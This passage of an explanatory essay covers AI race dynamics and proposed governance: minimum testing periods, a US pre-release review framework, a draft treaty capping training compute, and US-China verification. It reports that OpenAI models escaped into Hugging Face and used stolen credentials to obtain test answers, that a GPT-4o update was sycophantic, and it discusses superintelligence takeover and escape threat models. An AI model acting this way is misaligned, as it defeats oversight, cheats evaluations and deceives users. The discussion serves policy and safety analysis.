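Outside the AI companies, the same wish to produce more with fewer people could lead employers to cut jobs. The race between developers would probably be a secondary cause, because employers would want to replace staff with cheap chatbots even if only one company sold them. Competition may still make the chatbots cheaper and better sooner.

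### Animals and superintelligence

Human review assumes that people can understand what they are checking. With a superintelligence they might not, and people would then depend on how it chose to treat them. On 12 August 2025, Adler published an essay called "At our discretion", with the subtitle "To understand superintelligence, look to animals". The title and subtitle suggest an argument along these lines, though the premises here are a reconstruction and not his wording:

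1. People have great power over other animals because people are more intelligent and better organised, even where the animals are physically stronger.
2. How an animal fares therefore depends largely on what people want. People protect some species and farm others, and they destroy many habitats without meaning any harm to the animals there.
3. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage over people.
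4. People would then live at its discretion, and their safety would depend on what it wanted.

The argument is compatible with a superintelligence that treats people well. Pets and protected species often live well, but they didn't secure that treatment for themselves and couldn't enforce it if people changed their minds.

One objection is that people design AI systems, whereas chimpanzees and other animals did not choose human motives. AI developers choose the training data and rewards, can test the result, and can start again if they don't like it. They might therefore build a superintelligence that wants people to do well, in which case the third premise could be true without putting anyone in danger.

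One reply is that developers have less control over a model's motives than the word "design" implies. They set up a training process, but they don't specify the inner workings of the system it produces. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes such minds as "grown rather than crafted". In this view, a superintelligence would pursue some strange goal that training had produced by accident, and human extinction would be a side effect. It would be dangerous even if its makers weren't malicious and it didn't resent its instructions.

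A second reply assumes the developers have more control. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it wanted to obey. Ants that could give people orders might ask for sugar, but they couldn't write a good rule about pesticides or land use, because they understand neither.

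The GPT-4o update is a small example of the first reply. OpenAI had written down that its models shouldn't be sycophantic, but its training produced a sycophantic model. OpenAI also noticed within days and withdrew the update, whereas no animal could do the same to people. The replies show that designing an AI system doesn't guarantee control over it, but not that control is impossible. The comparison with animals doesn't justify a prediction of a bad outcome as confident as the supplement's.

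A superintelligence would have this power over people whether it was built in a race or by a single cautious laboratory. The cautious laboratory could take longer to test and correct its systems while they were still weak enough to correct, and it could decide not to build the superintelligence. A company in a race could also decide not to, but a rival may build it anyway.

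## Rules proposed for AI companies and rival countries

Adler wants rules that bind all AI companies, whether or not they are careful. According to the show notes, his conversation with Docker covers international rules, and audits before anyone trains a superintelligent model. In the spring of 2025 he had already written about a fairly modest rule for companies and a much more demanding deal between the United States and China.

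### A minimum testing period

In April 2025, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI, which would require developers to test a model for a set time before releasing it. He gave the reason in the subtitle of his essay: "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind."

Suppose company A finishes training a model on 1 March, company B finishes on 1 April, and both must test for eight weeks. A can release on 26 April and B on 27 May. A keeps its one-month lead, and B can't overtake it by skipping the tests and releasing in early April. In the earlier two-company example, each company expected a payoff of 10 if both rushed and 46 if both tested. The rule would make both test, so the companies themselves would have a reason to want it.

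The right length for the testing period is harder to determine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most tests. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented window for any recent model at the time. A four-week minimum would match the best practice of 2025 and rule out the rushed tests of o3, but it would still be too short to catch the GPT-4 capabilities that testers discovered only after two months.

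A regulator would also have to decide when the testing period starts, because developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. The public may get a version that nobody tested for long unless changes restart the period, but if every change does, a company that finds a flaw in the seventh week has a reason not to fix it. The regulator would probably have to allow small repairs without a restart and judge what counts as small. Catching cheats should be easier, because a developer could register a cryptographic fingerprint of the model on the first day of testing, and an inspector could compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale.

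*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that delaying release widens the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else, unless development slows down too. A company that holds a model back for eight weeks can use it during that time to build the next one. The rule also doesn't stop companies from racing to finish training. The first company to start the waiting period can still release first, so each might freeze its model sooner than it would like, giving customers a worse product.

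The rule may not cover some developers. In the two-company example, binding only one company would cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, but it would also lower that company's payoff from 10 to 0 and raise its rival's to 60. The company that obeyed would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against the rule. A country could reduce the unfairness by applying the rule to every model sold there, wherever its developer is based, but it could do much less about a foreign model that anyone can download.

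Extra testing time helps little if the tests are poor. When a model can recognise a test, eight weeks of similar tests may reveal no more than one week would. A minimum period also doesn't settle which results should stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem with OpenAI's proposal for a compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under that proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A fixed minimum would at least prevent an early release, but an understaffed evaluator could still run out of time.

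Evaluators also need an agreed standard to check companies against. In May 2026, Adler and Page Hedley, another former OpenAI employee, launched Guidelight AI Standards, which has one standard for transparency and another for control. A shared transparency standard can make it easier to compare companies' safety disclosures and notice omissions. But companies don't have to follow a private standard unless a law or contract requires them to.

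### The American voluntary framework

The United States now has an arrangement a little like a testing period, which President Trump created on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous virus would apparently not qualify.

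Adler wants a minimum period, but "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and stay within the wording. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The White House postponed the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, and the final version had the shorter window, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The government seems to have cut back a precaution because it was worried about a rival, as Adler argues companies do.

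Trump's order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but his administration has still restricted some models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

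The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could hinder international testing.

The secrecy also weakens the framework as a remedy for racing. A company can wait without fear of falling behind if it knows that its competitors have to wait too, but it can't learn that from rules it isn't allowed to read. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* makes the related complaint that the public and the companies' own employees have a right to know how the system works. On the other hand, the government now has to develop a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'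 *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory regime would need one.

### Audits before training

Rules about releases can't cover a model that its developer never plans to release. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

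Companies also use models internally before releasing them to the public. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. During internal use, a model might misbehave while doing the company's work, or someone might steal it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) therefore recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast what future models will be able to do, and avoid developing models that their safeguards can't handle.

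Laws in California and New York, along with the EU's code of practice, already address part of this problem by requiring developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. But developers write these reports themselves, so an outside auditor would still add an independent check.

An auditor can't test a model before it is trained, so an audit at that stage would have to cover the company's plans, such as how much computing power it will use, how it will prevent theft and what finding would make it stop. The company could also show what smaller versions of the model can do, though nobody can reliably predict from this when a dangerous ability will appear. Such an audit would probably detect an unprepared company more reliably than a dangerous model.

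### A draft treaty with limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes much more than an audit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the halt everywhere. People could still use existing AI.

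The agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Coalition must approve and monitor |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that the agreement would ban a new training run of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the amount used for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model from January 2025.

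To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips from the factory, search for those already sold, and give inspectors physical access to large data centres. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule quite easily, but it would struggle to break the ban.

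Better algorithms would gradually defeat these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After $n$ years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations with only

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^n}.$$

This falls to 10²² after about 4.2 years, when a developer could train an equally capable model without seeking permission. The agreement therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. Although such research is much easier to hide than a data centre, monitoring it may be feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

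The agreement would stop developers before training because a dangerous model can do harm as soon as someone runs it. Once such a model exists, governments would have to police how people use AI as well as how companies train it, which would be more intrusive. They would also have to do this once AI can do much of the work of improving AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. That is still some way from automating the research itself, but the agreement looks harder to carry out than it did when Scher and colleagues designed it.

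Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. A country might also run a secret project or refuse to join. The coalition would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate. They also concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

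### "Contain and verify"

Adler bases his case for an agreement with China more on the threat each country poses to the other than on the risk of extinction. In his May 2025 essay on "contain and verify", he argues that the competition between the United States and China has no finish line, because China can still build a powerful system after America does.

Adler gives the example of AI that could disrupt the command of America's nuclear weapons. If a Chinese system could do this even a small percentage of the time, the United States would have a serious problem, and having a more reliable system to use against China wouldn't solve it. China has the same reason to fear an American system. Each country therefore wants the other never to build certain kinds of AI, so the two have a basis for bargaining.

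Each country would also need proof that the other had stopped. Adler thinks researchers have badly neglected ways to confirm that a country isn't building AGI. The chips that train a new model can also run an existing one, so an inspector who finds a large data centre still has to work out what the chips are being used for. Better methods would be useful whether or not America was ahead, because they could help it enforce a lead or help both countries avoid the race.

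One commenter on the essay objected that China would never accept yielding. Adler replied that the countries could agree to develop powerful AI only through an international collaboration. Both governments might accept that more easily than giving up powerful AI altogether, but they would still need to verify compliance, since each would wonder whether the other had a secret project at home.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, instead proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. They would also share some methods, such as tests of whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Sheehan would give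 even an adversary a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to take Chinese promises on trust, but he thinks they can tell from detailed conversations whether their counterparts understand a risk. Without such contact, each side will tend to assume the other is racing recklessly. American technology companies have encouraged that assumption, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

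Parallel action should work best against dangers that a country fears from its own AI. For example, neither government wants a system that escapes its control. Parallel action is much less promising in Adler's nuclear example, where one country may want the system that the other fears. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

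The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development later, if necessary. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. They are mainly worried about AI that speeds up its own development. Much like Adler, they argue that nobody acts alone because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

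The Next Web reports that the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would hold back if American companies did. That is a good objection to an American slowdown. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But the signatories want tools that would let countries slow down together, and Catalini's question is a reason to develop them, though China might not agree to use them.

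Other critics suspect that the large companies want rules to keep out smaller competitors. Strict limits on training could well have that effect, because the leaders would keep their existing models and newcomers couldn't catch up. A slowdown could also hurt many people who have never worked for an AI company, because roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop." Adler's argument is one answer to that, but the companies' record gives Sinofsky some support. Three weeks before the letter, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*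 (2026). The Institute campaigns on this issue, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old promises with the new ones.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since gone further than the letter, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him on 9 September, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

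That month, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development themselves. This would be quicker than waiting for a treaty. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so even a voluntary slowdown might need government permission.
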